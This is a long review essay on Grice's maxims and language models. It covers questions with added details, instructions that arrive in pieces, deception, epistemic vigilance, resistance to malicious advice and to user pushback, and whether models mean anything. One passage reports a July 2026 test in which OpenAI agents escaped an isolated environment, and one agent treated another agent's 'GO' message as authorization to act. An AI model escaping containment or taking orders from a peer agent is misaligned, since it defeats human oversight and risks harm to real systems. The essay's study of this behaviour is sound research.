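Sometimes the unneeded detail is a single adjective. In *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles*, Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2026) asked four models from 2024 or earlier questions about photographs. They had the same models add details to the questions, so that "Are the cat's eyes open?" became "Are the gray cat's eyes open?", and paid online workers to check that the answer stayed the same. The researchers say that such questions "violate" Grice's maxims, but they use the word for any breach. Many of the questions would hardly count as breaches in ordinary talk, where people often mention a colour they don't need to.

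On questions with a yes-or-no or numerical answer, the added details lowered accuracy by an average of 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 13% for GPT-4o and the small open model LLaVA. GPT-4o's average is high largely because its accuracy fell by 38% on questions that Gemini had altered. Its average drop across the other three sets was only 4%.

The researchers also had models add details to questions without seeing the picture, so many of the details were false. In one photograph, a woman is holding a doughnut that isn't blue. Asked whether she is holding a blue doughnut, people said yes and GPT-4o said no. When people answered yes, the models agreed only 45% to 63% of the time, compared with 86% to 92% when people answered no. People apparently overlooked the false detail, as they do with Moses and the ark, or decided that the colour didn't matter. The models' answer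 is more accurate, but it suggests that she has no doughnut. The most helpful reply would be "Yes, but it isn't blue", but the researchers had told the models to answer in a single word.

Shah and colleagues also compared questions altered by people with questions altered by models. All four models answered the human-altered questions more accurately. The researchers suggest that models handle human breaches better because they learned from human text. That is plausible, but people also added fewer words (2.1 on average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 for the models), and a shorter addition has less scope to mislead.

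They also conclude that people need less effort to deal with the breaches that models wrote, but their measurements don't support this. On average, people took slightly longer to simplify and answer the questions altered by models (74.2 seconds) than those altered by people (73.4 seconds).

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

People also leave out important information, and often supply it later. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues tested how models cope with this by taking complete tasks, such as writing a short program or a database query, and having a simulated user reveal them one piece per turn. Performance fell by roughly 30%, according to *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). When the models received all the pieces in one message, they did nearly as well as with the original task, so the pieces still contained the necessary information.

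The models tended to answer before they had enough information, fill the gaps with guesses, and then keep those guesses. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list of names, and the model immediately writes one that sorts by first name. Two messages later, the user mentions that the list is for a phone book. By then the program is part of the text the model is continuing, and the most natural continuation is a slightly altered version of it. The model may add a column for telephone numbers but still sort by first name.

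Even a model that usually revises its guesses can end up with many wrong answers. Suppose a task has four missing details. The model guesses each one correctly 60% of the time and corrects 80% of its wrong guesses once the user supplies the detail. The probability that any one detail ends up right is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, but the probability that all four do is only 0.92⁴, or about 72%.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* objects that early guesses aren't simply errors, and that the simulated users left wrong ones uncorrected. Clark and Schaefer's account supports the objection. If someone shows you a program that sorts by first name and you move on without complaint, you have given evidence that you accept it. A real user would often say "No, by surname", and the test leaves out this repair. The test is fairer as a measure of what happens when users don't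 read each draft carefully, which is probably common with long programs.

### How much harm do a model's own replies do?

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the experiment on the same 627 tasks with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The size of the drop varied with the task and the model, and models that did better with complete instructions didn't necessarily do better when the instructions came in pieces.

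The researchers then took the finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply by the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, although a large improvement would be expected if the model's old guesses were the main problem. In a smaller set of conversations, scores rose by 0.069, and by almost the same amount when "Acknowledged" was repeated to match the length of the old replies. The benefit therefore came from removing the replies' content rather than shortening the text. The average is small partly because replacing every reply also removes useful work.

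Replacing one reply at a time had clearer effects. In 64% of the 237 conversations that had gone worse than the complete version of the task, at least one replacement improved the result. This percentage is high partly because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation. If each had an independent 10% chance of helping, 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% of conversations would improve at least once. Most replacements changed nothing, so the harm seems to come from a few replies rather than the history as a whole.

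A model may not be able to tell which reply caused the problem. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites research in which models struggled to correct themselves without outside feedback, but could often fix a mistake once told where it was. Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that small models largely closed the gap after learning from their own answers to the complete tasks. Users can get some of the same benefit by starting again with everything they have said in one message.

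### Unclear instructions passed along a chain

An unclear instruction is more dangerous when several assistants pass it on. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a head of state tells an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry about an action, without saying whether the ministry should prepare for it or carry it out. The assistant chooses the more drastic reading and doesn't mention the other. The ministry's assistant then treats the letter as an order and summarizes it in a confident tone, which the minister takes as a sign of urgency.

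Each step is an ordinary misunderstanding, but nobody asks what the message meant. In conversations between people, someone starts a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, according to research that Abbaschian cites. Without repairs, errors accumulate. If each of four handovers has a 5% chance of changing the meaning, the message arrives changed about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴).

### Three directors and a builder

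VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, tested language models in a team where each member knows something the others need. Three directors each see one side of a 3×3×3 structure made of coloured blocks. A builder, who can't see any of these views, must build it from their instructions. Everyone can see the board. In each of 20 turns, the directors give instructions, and the builder either follows one by adding or removing a single block, or asks for clarification. The models played all the parts in a text-only simulation.

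The researchers use "flout" for any breach of a maxim, including accidents, and their directors were never trying to imply anything.

They begin with a theorem about when an instruction is fully usable. Write φ(*u*) for the facts that an instruction *u* states, φ(*d*) for the facts in the director's private view, and φ(*w*) for the facts that are already true of the board. The instruction must meet two conditions:

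- **True and new.** Every fact in φ(*u*) is also in φ(*d*), and at least one of them isn't yet in φ(*w*).
- **Recoverable.** The builder can work out exactly what the director meant, which requires |φ(*u*) ∩ φ(*d*)| / |φ(*u*) ∪ (φ(*d*) − φ(*w*))| = 1. The top of the fraction counts the stated facts that are true of the director's view. The bottom counts everything stated together with everything the board still lacks.

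Suppose a director's side is complete except for a red block on the left and a blue one on the right. If she names both, the fraction is 2/2 and the instruction is fully usable. If she names only the red one, the fraction is 1/2. If she says the left block should be green, the instruction isn't true of her view and fails the first condition.

According to the theorem, an instruction is fully usable exactly when it obeys all four groups of maxims. Breaking Quality or Relation makes it fail the first condition, and breaking Quantity or Manner makes it fail the second. A capable builder may work out what a wordy or ambiguous instruction means, but cannot identify the right block from an instruction that describes the wrong one. The researchers therefore predict that breaches of Quality and Relation will lead to failed moves, such as placing a block where nothing supports it, while breaches of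 Quantity and Manner will lead to moves that are possible but often wrong.

The prediction is reasonable, but the theorem supports it less than it seems to. Much of the result follows from the definitions, because the researchers define the maxims in nearly the same terms as the conditions. Their division of the maxims also doesn't hold. They define padding as stating facts outside the director's view, so padding already fails the first condition. Ambiguity lowers the fraction only if one of the readings is also outside the director's view, in which case it fails the first condition too. Harmless padding, such as mentioning a block that is already in place, doesn't lower the fraction. Omission is the only breach that fails the second condition alone.

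### How the teams did

The structures were about 30% complete on average at the start. The table combines the results for different pairings of two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini:

| | Percentage points added in 20 turns | Complete at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One builder who sees every view and gets suggested moves | 62–64 | 92–93% |
| Directors and builder who all see every view | 10–16 | 40–46% |
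| Private views, with an exploration tool | 6–8 | not reported |
| Private views, without the tool | 1–5 | not reported |

Most of the loss in performance came when models had to work through instructions, even though nothing was hidden. Hiding the views then roughly halved the remaining performance. Models that solved mazes alone but failed in pairs had the same trouble. However, part of the first drop may have occurred because the lone builder, unlike the teams, received three legal moves based on the real target each turn.

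The exploration tool interprets each director's instruction and estimates how far it would advance the structure toward the target. It helped in every pairing, though not always significantly. VanderHoeven and colleagues take this as evidence that builders do better when they can consider several interpretations. But the estimate also gives the builder information about the target that no director has told it, so the teams without the tool are a better test of communication.

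Telling the builder to consider whether each instruction was informative, truthful, relevant and clear made little difference. With the tool, this advice raised progress from 5.8 to 8.7 points when GPT-4.1-mini played every part, a gain of borderline statistical significance. With GPT-5.4-mini as the directors, the change was negligible. Without the tool, the advice lowered progress in all three pairings. The researchers infer that GPT-5.4-mini's instructions are clear enough to take literally, but the differences are too small to establish this.

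### Which breaches did the most harm?

To compare the maxims, the researchers needed countable signs of a breach. They also added small open models as directors, some trained on instructions that builders had acted on.

| Maxim | What counted as a breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | A judge model found the block, its size or its layer wrong | Fewer successful moves |
| Relation | The builder followed a director whose side was already complete | More failed moves |
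| Quantity | The instruction was long | More failed moves with GPT-4.1-mini as builder, but not with GPT-5.4-mini |
| Manner | A director gave two instructions in one turn | No clear effect |

VanderHoeven and colleagues rank the harm in this order, with Quality worst and Manner least serious. They ranked the maxims by the statistical significance of each effect, which depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the effect. The order is still plausible, because a wrong instruction should do more damage than a wordy one. However, the link between an instruction's accuracy and the correctness of the resulting move was weak, with an overall correlation of about 0.06 or 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match.

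Some of the signs also measure the maxims poorly. A long instruction may contain exactly what the builder needs. A director who names two missing blocks in one turn counts as violating Manner, although the theorem requires her to mention everything still missing. The experiment therefore supports the claim that false and irrelevant instructions hurt these teams, but not a general ranking of the four maxims.

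Teams with more accurate directors didn't reliably perform better. One kind of training raised the share of details that Qwen3.5-9B got right from 57% to 96%, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini, but the researchers report that it often hindered progress on the structure.

The analysis of failures also counted a builder's request for clarification as a failed move, although such requests can help a group reach agreement. In a recording of people doing the original task with real blocks, the group exchanged 23 short remarks in the 30 seconds before the builder removed one block. Two directors disagreed about whether a block was green or yellow, and the builder kept asking which one they meant until everyone agreed on the colour of the block underneath. In the simulation, each of those questions would have used up one of the builder's 20 turns.

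## Partners with a motive to mislead

The directors in the block-building game wanted the builder to succeed, and their false instructions were mistakes. Other speakers break the maxims on purpose and hide it. Deception depends on the cooperative principle as much as honest talk does, because it works only on a listener who expects the speaker to cooperate.

### Lies and misleading truths

A liar says something he believes to be false and relies on the hearer's trust that he is following the maxim of Quality. A speaker can also mislead with a true statement that has a false implicature. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of an investigator, funded by a drug company, who reports that some patients improved and omits that most did not. Suppose a doctor has asked him whether the drug works. She may reason like this:

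1. He has said that some patients improved.
2. That is relevant to my question only if he thinks the drug helped them.
3. If the drug had failed most patients, I would need to know, and he would have told me.
4. So the drug works reasonably well.

Steps 2 and 3 apply the maxims of Relation and Quantity to an investigator who is exploiting them. If the doctor complains, the investigator can reply that he never said the drug worked, because a speaker can take back an implicature.

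Misleading truths can be as effective as lies. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) found this in a randomized experiment, reported in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*.

### Sorting deception by maxim

In 1987 and 1988 the communication scholar Steven McCornack asked people what they would say in situations that had led others to lie. The typical answer mixed truth and falsehood, although he had expected to sort the answers into true and false ones. In 1992 he published information manipulation theory, which treats deceptive messages as hidden violations of Grice's maxims and classifies them by the maxim they break. Suppose a man is selling a car whose gearbox fails on long drives, and a buyer asks whether it has given him any trouble.

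| Maxim | Seller's answer |
|---|---|
| Quality | "None at all." |
| Quantity | "It needed new tyres in the spring." |
| Relation | "My sister has driven the same model for years." |
| Manner | "One or two matters of a mechanical nature have arisen, as they do." |

Of the four answers, only "None at all" has to be false. In experiments by McCornack and Timothy Levine, people rated all four kinds of answer as deceptive, and false statements as the most deceptive. A 1999 study in Hong Kong found that people there considered only breaches of Quality and Relation deceptive. *Deception, trust, and credibility*, which reports an experiment on negotiation, suggests that people judge such breaches dishonest when they know the truth. The buyer doesn't know about the gearbox, so he has no reason to object to the remark about tyres. McCornack and his colleagues also consider omission the most common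 form of deception, which helps explain why people detect so little of it.

Scott Jacobs and colleagues objected in 1996 that the theory describes what speakers do to information but not how they create false implicatures. The answer about tyres, for example, deceives the buyer because he assumes the seller would have mentioned anything worse. The objection is sound, and McCornack himself later said his account wasn't really a theory. The account is still useful as a classification, because a test for false statements alone would miss most of the kinds of deception in the table.

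### Why hearers check what they are told

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that hearers want true and relevant information, while speakers want to affect the hearer in some way, which a false statement may do as well as a true one. If hearers believed everything, speakers would deceive them whenever doing so was useful, and listening could stop being worthwhile. Since people do keep listening to each other, Sperber and colleagues infer that hearers must be fairly good at deciding whom and what to believe. They use the term "epistemic vigilance" for checking whether a source is competent and honest and whether the message fits what the hearer already believes.

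Vigilance also affects what speakers say. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) argues that speakers are honest largely because they expect hearers to check their claims.

This account is compatible with Grice's, because understanding a remark is different from believing it. When Andy objects that champagne is too expensive for Joan to bring to dinner, Barbara replies, "Joan has money." Andy works out that Barbara means Joan has enough money for champagne, even if he still thinks Joan is poor. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where we trust other people not to bump into us but also watch where they are going.

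Fang and colleagues model vigilance as reasoning about what else the speaker could have said. Suppose a drug is equally likely to have helped most patients in a trial or failed most of them, and in either case some patients improved and some did not. A speaker can then truthfully say "some patients improved" or "some patients did not improve". A helpful speaker mentions the larger group nine times out of ten, while a promoter always mentions the improvement.

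| Listener's view of the speaker | Chance that the drug helped most, after "some improved" | After "some did not improve" |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 90% | 10% |
| Equally likely to be helpful or a promoter | 63% | 10% |
| A promoter | 50% | Never said |

In the middle row, the listener expects to hear "some improved" with probability 0.95 if the drug helped most patients and 0.55 if it didn't, so after hearing it, the listener puts the probability that the drug helped most patients at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55) = 63%. "Some did not improve" is still equally strong evidence, because a promoter would not have said it. If the promoter could also have said "most patients improved", his choice of "some" would show that most did not.

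Vigilance makes learning slower. The listener in the middle row needs to hear "some improved" from about four independent speakers to become as confident as the trusting listener is after one. In Fang and colleagues' simulations, trusting listeners learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easily swayed, while vigilant listeners learned more slowly but more accurately, even from speakers who only wanted to persuade.

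In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had people guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues. They found limits in how well people reasoned about clues that were random or that came from someone who could mislead but not lie.

### Do models discount self-interested advice?

Models discount advice from people with selfish motives much as humans do, at least in simple experiments. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, adapted two experiments from psychology. In one, two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in pictures. The second player, whose pictures were harder, saw either the first player's advice or that player's private answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied more on the private answer, as people do. The models also changed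 their estimates more when the players shared the rewards than when the players competed. Step-by-step reasoning made the models rely more on both kinds of information, and much more than people did.

In the other experiment, someone recommends a product, and the listener knows how close the speaker is to them and what the speaker earns by recommending it. The researchers compared the models' judgments with a rational model in which speakers weigh the listener's benefit *R*_L against their own, *R*_S:

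λ*R*_L + (1 − λ)*R*_S,

where λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for a selfless one. Suppose a bad product costs the listener 5 and earns the speaker 10. For a friend with λ = 0.9, recommending it is worth −4.5 + 1 = −3.5, so he won't. For a stranger with λ = 0.2, it is worth −1 + 8 = 7, so he will. A recommendation from the friend is therefore good evidence that the product isn't bad, and one from the stranger is not.

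| Correlation of judgments | With people | With the rational model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| o1 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the large models without built-in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 followed the rational model well when it received the recommendation itself (0.79), but not when it advised a user who had received one (−0.14).

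These correlations show that the better models ranked the speakers sensibly, but not that they estimated each speaker's reliability accurately. A model that overestimated every speaker's reliability by the same amount would get the same correlation. Each model also judged all 16 combinations of speaker and reward in one conversation, which made it obvious that these were the two factors that mattered.

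### Sponsored videos

The models did much worse with real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B to rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness, and how much the channel gained from the deal. A vigilant model's ratings of the channel and the deal should predict its rating of the product. The correlation between the product ratings and the rational model's predictions was at most 0.19, and often close to zero.

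The researchers then added a sentence asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives. The correlation rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, significantly in eight, but never exceeded 0.31. Even with this reminder, the models were generally more consistent on short transcripts than on long ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that other details distract the models from the speaker's motives.

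That is probably part of the explanation, but the videos also varied less than the invented cases. Every channel was promoting a sponsor's product, whereas the speakers in the earlier experiment ranged from strangers to lovers and earned anything from nothing to a large reward. When motives vary little, they can't explain much of the variation in judgments, even if the reader is vigilant. The low correlations also don't show that people would do better, because the comparison was only with the rational model.

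### Skill at a task and resistance to bad advice

An agent can be good at a task and still be easy to mislead. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, separate the two by first measuring how well an agent does alone, then how its score changes when it receives advice. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on three kinds of task:

- finding a safe download among websites, some of which led to viruses (4 tasks)
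- choosing the best of four online listings, one of them a scam (10 tasks)
- choosing which of four proposed code changes would safely fix a security flaw (10 tasks)

The adviser was another model, GPT-5, which had the right answer. The researchers told it either to help the agent or to mislead it. They told the agent only that the suggestions came from an outside adviser.

The agents solved about 71% of the tasks on average on their own. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to about 31%. Resistance to malicious advice also varied widely within one model, as Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 percentage points on the websites but only 10 on the code.

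Robinson and colleagues conclude that skill and resistance are largely separate, because scores without advice hardly predicted scores under malicious advice (*r* = 0.28). That correlation comes from only 18 pairs of scores, one for each model on each kind of task, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.66. The experiment shows that a good score without advice doesn't guarantee resistance, but the two could still be moderately linked.

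The agents had some ability to recognise bad advice. When the researchers asked them to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, they gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. Robinson and colleagues attribute the agents' reliance on bad advice to naive trust. Similarly, earlier work found that models can identify an ambiguous question when asked, yet still answer it without mentioning the ambiguity. In both cases, the models may make the judgment only when asked.

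### Correction or manipulation?

A model that never gives in to a user would pass a test of resistance, but nobody could correct it. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore challenged seven models both when their answers were right and when they were wrong. If a model gives in to a share *H* of users who are right and a share *F* of users who are wrong, its ability to distinguish them is

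*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A model that gives in to 80% of the users who are right and 20% of those who are wrong scores 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. One that gives in to 98% and 93% scores only about 0.58, although it accepts more corrections.

The two GPT-6 models scored 1.5 to 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to at least 96% of users whether they were right or wrong, so its score can't be estimated reliably. More forceful wording made little difference in most models but made the GPT-6 models give in less.

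When users cited a book that the model couldn't consult, five models gave in more readily, and four became worse at distinguishing users who were right from users who were wrong. Users who were right cited real books and users who were wrong cited invented ones, so the citations should have helped a model that knew the literature tell them apart.

### A mystery story as an uncooperative source

Mystery writers mislead readers without lying. They include the evidence needed to solve the case but draw attention away from it. In their pilot study *WORTH Benchmark*, Zou and Xu (2026) had models read two original Chinese mysteries, pick out the key sentences, and name the people involved in the killing. The study covers only 70 runs, 67 of which they could score.

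In the second story, 31 of 37 usable runs named the same three innocent people, sometimes with others. In 25 runs, the chosen clues included a sentence that cast suspicion on a character, but no run chose the sentence just before it, which helped to clear a suspect. Finding more clues didn't reliably lead to better conclusions. The run that found the most key sentences, ten of 20, named nobody who was guilty.

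The shared mistake is weaker evidence than it looks because the question was ambiguous. It asked who took part in the homicide without saying which death it meant. The second story describes two new deaths and also reviews the one from the first story, in which two of the three people were guilty. Some models may therefore have answered correctly about a different death. Zou and Xu acknowledge this ambiguity. They also have not yet analysed the human players' results, so the same story might mislead people just as often.

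### Why vigilance is harder for a model

People often know something about the person who is talking to them. Sperber and colleagues describe research in which even three-year-olds preferred informants who had been accurate before. A model often has no record of earlier conversations with its user, so it can't check whether that person has misled it before. Concern for reputation helps keep people honest with each other, but it has little effect on a user who can escape the consequences of a lie by starting a new session.

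A model that communicates in text also can't see the speaker's face, but this may matter less. People form impressions of trustworthiness from a face in a tenth of a second, yet research shows that even trained observers find it hard to spot lies from behaviour. Models have an advantage in checking content because they can compare a claim with a wide range of knowledge, though this helps more against a false statement about history than against a seller's silence about his gearbox.

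Text from users, documents and other agents also reaches a model in a single stream. Developers label the parts, but the model has to work out how much authority each one deserves. Robinson and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, but when another agent wrote "GO" on a shared message board, the first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead. An employee who found that note would normally ask who wrote it and whether that person had the authority to give the order.

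### What suspicion costs

Making a model more suspicious also makes it reject good advice. Robinson and colleagues tried a warning that the advice might be manipulative, and a program they call a vigilance harness. The harness has the model choose an action without seeing the advice, and separately rate the action the adviser recommends. It follows the adviser only if its estimate of the adviser's usefulness is higher than its estimate of the model's ability.

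| Approximate share of tasks solved | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, agents did about as well as they did without any advice (71%). This follows from the researchers' formula. The estimate of the adviser's usefulness starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.5 + *v*²/4 after one piece of advice that the model gives a positive rating *v*. An agent that is right 70% of the time on its own therefore overrules its own choice only if *v* is above about 0.89. The models rated helpful advice at only 0.54 on average, so in tasks with a single decision, the harness will mostly ignore the adviser.

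The harness gains 36 points when the adviser is malicious and loses 17 when the adviser is helpful, so it is worthwhile only if more than about 32% of advisers are malicious. Above about 39%, the developer would do even better to withhold all advice from the agent. Both thresholds are lower if installing a virus is much worse than missing a bargain.

Basta and colleagues found a similar drawback when they told models to change an answer only for reasons that held up when re-examined. When users claimed authority, the instruction reduced how often Llama 3.3 70B gave in to those who were wrong from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often the model accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna gave in less often to users whether they were right or wrong, and became no better at telling them apart.

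Models can avoid much of this trade-off when they have a separate, trusted source of information. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had models act as customer-support agents who could change an account only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven models never made an unauthorized change, however much the user pressed them, and carried out at least 98% of the authorized ones. The five included Llama, which had given in to nearly everyone on questions of fact. These agents didn't have to judge whether the customer was honest, because the system had already verified the customer's identity. A doctor reading about a drug trial has no comparable source to check whether the investigator left out patients.

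## Whether a model can mean something or share common ground

The drug company's investigator who writes "some patients improved" wants the doctor to conclude that the drug works. A language model summarising the trial may write the same sentence and lead the doctor to the same conclusion, but philosophers disagree about whether the model meant her to draw it, or meant anything at all. Grice treated an implicature as part of what a speaker means, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry, the idea needs a theory of meaning to be fully developed.

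### Meaning as an intention the hearer recognises

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, began by separating two senses of "mean". If someone's spots mean measles, he has measles. But if three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, there may still be empty seats, because the conductor may have made a mistake. Words have meaning in the second sense. Grice denied that this kind of meaning is just what people have learned to conclude from a sign. If a man puts on a tailcoat, people may conclude that he is going to a dance, but putting on the coat doesn't mean that in the second sense.

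Grice reached his own account in three steps:

1. **The speaker intends the audience to believe something.** This isn't enough. Someone who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder wants the detective to suspect B, but the handkerchief doesn't mean that B did it.
2. **The speaker also intends the audience to recognise this intention.** Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. He wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this, but he has shown her that John is dead, not told her.
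3. **The speaker also intends this recognition to help produce the belief.** A photograph of Mrs X with an overfamiliar Mr Y would make her husband suspicious even if he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will do so only if he thinks the artist is trying to inform him and isn't just doodling.

Only the drawing meets all three conditions. A person therefore means something by intending to affect an audience "by means of the recognition of this intention". The account also covers requests. A policeman who waves at a car to stop it means something, while one who stops it by standing in its way does not. Grice added that recognising the intention must give the audience a reason to respond. If a man blushed automatically whenever he recognised that a grunt was intended to make him blush, the grunt would still mean nothing.

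Suppose a chatbot tells a stranded driver that there is a garage round the corner. On Grice's account, the chatbot means this only if it intends the driver to believe it, and to believe it partly because he recognises that intention. Even people who think a program can have goals may doubt that it has such a complicated intention. But the sentence has its usual meaning in English even if nobody meant anything by it on that occasion. Grice tentatively explained this usual meaning by what people in general intend when they use the sentence.

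However, Grice didn't require speakers to have elaborate thoughts, and he observed that people rarely plan explicitly what they will mean. When they haven't planned it, we assume that they intend what people normally convey with those words, and we use the context to settle doubts. For example, someone who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump. A chatbot's replies often make sense by the same criteria, but these can't settle whether the chatbot has intentions. Grice used them to find out *which* intention a person had, when nobody doubted that the person had one.

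### Attitudes about each other's attitudes

Common ground raises a similar problem, because Stalnaker defines it in terms of what people think about each other. Something is common ground when everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, explain how common ground changes as people talk. Suppose two friends agree that it will be sunny but haven't settled whether it will be warm enough for the beach. If one asserts that it will be warm enough, she is proposing to add this to the common ground, and the proposal succeeds if the other agrees. Stalnaker calls a context defective when the partners' assumptions differ without their noticing. For example, if John thinks Jones murdered Smith and Mary thinks Brown did, they can talk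 at length about "the murderer of Smith" while forming beliefs about different men.

A chatbot can arguably accept something in this sense. If a user asks it to assume that sales will double, and it uses that assumption in all its later calculations, it treats the assumption as true for the purposes of the conversation. The higher levels are harder to attribute to a chatbot because they consist of beliefs about what the user accepts. If the chatbot has no beliefs, it can't share common ground in Stalnaker's sense, even if the conversation goes smoothly.

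People don't consciously go through these levels either, but the levels affect what they do. If Fred doesn't know whether Barney has heard about Betty's visit, he will mention it before asking where they should take her. Researchers can test whether a model also adjusts to what its partner has been told, even if they disagree about whether the model has beliefs.

### Does the reader supply the meaning?

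Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argue that language models don't communicate. People understand language by working out what the speaker believes and intends. When the writer is absent, they form a rough picture of who the writer is and what the writer expects readers to know, and they do the same with a model's text. For example, GPT-3 continued a set of questions about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary organisation, with a long career history for the group's leader, including dates and military units. A reader naturally takes this as a report by someone who knows the subject. Bender and colleagues argue that there is no such person, so any implied meaning the reader finds is an illusion. They call the model a "stochastic parrot" because it joins pieces of language according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning.

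Readers can also attribute a program's words to the wrong person. In one case, a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and a translation program turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police arrested him.

The argument describes readers well, but they also supply a great deal when they read human writing, so their contribution can't show that a model contributes nothing. To support that conclusion, Bender, Gebru and colleagues claim that a model's text can't reflect any intent because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Yet people wrote most of that data to share their thoughts with readers, and a model could have learned something about their purposes without taking part in those exchanges. The claim also fits later chatbots less well, since some developers now reward replies based on how a conversation with a simulated user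 turns out.

### Models of the people who wrote the text

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models learn about writers' purposes. A writer forms an intention based on her beliefs and desires, then expresses it in words. A model is given only the words, but it can predict them better if it can infer the beliefs, desires and intention behind them. For example, to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", it helps to know what else the writer probably believes. Andreas claims that models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these influence what the models write next.

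Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the propositions in set A, a third believe those in set B, and a third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten propositions by one author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it anything about the authors. A simple classifier identified the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state five steps into an article.

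That is probably about as well as anyone could do. Suppose each step is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes both sets will pick five propositions in a row from the same set with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, and will look like someone who believes only that set. The best possible accuracy is therefore 1 − (1/3 × 1/16), or about 98%. The representation also affected the network's output. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

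Andreas also cites evidence from real text. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of the 4,096 numbers in its internal state predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing that number at one extreme or the other made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. In another study, researchers edited a model's internal state so that it represented a beaker as empty, and the model never wrote an instruction to pour out that beaker.

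These experiments are good evidence that models can represent a writer's attitude or beliefs and use them. But they don't show the kind of intention Grice described. The number in Radford's network represents whether the reviewer liked the product, and there is no sign that it represents an aim to convince readers by getting them to recognise that aim. A model could also represent an intention without having it, just as a novelist can represent a murderer's plans without planning a murder.

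Andreas agrees that the encyclopedia network as a whole has no communicative intent, because its beliefs change from one article to the next. This reason applies less to a chatbot trained to answer as one consistent assistant. But consistency alone wouldn't show that the chatbot has the assistant's intentions, since an actor can play one character consistently for years.

### Taking part without being responsible

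In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton argues that whether a model can mean something depends on which theory of meaning one starts from. The usual argument against models assumes that genuine linguistic competence requires communicative intentions and that models lack them. Leighton accepts the second premise and rejects the first. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" is using language, though she can hardly have the full set of intentions Grice describes. A scribbled note that says "It's raining" can inform a passer-by even if the writer didn't mean to tell anyone. A defender of Grice can reply that the child at least wants to affect her listener, and that the note only shows that sentences have conventional meanings. The examples still make it hard to insist that every use of language requires the full set of intentions.

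Other theories set different requirements:

| Theory | What gives words or symbols their content | Do models qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Grice's | A speaker's intention that the audience recognises | No, if models lack intentions |
| Causal | Reliable causal links to things in the world | Disputed, since models might inherit the links from people who wrote the text |
| Biological function | A function, usually evolved, of tracking the world | Disputed, since a function given by designers might count |
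| Practice-based | A role in drawing conclusions, challenging claims and correcting them | Yes, at least in part |

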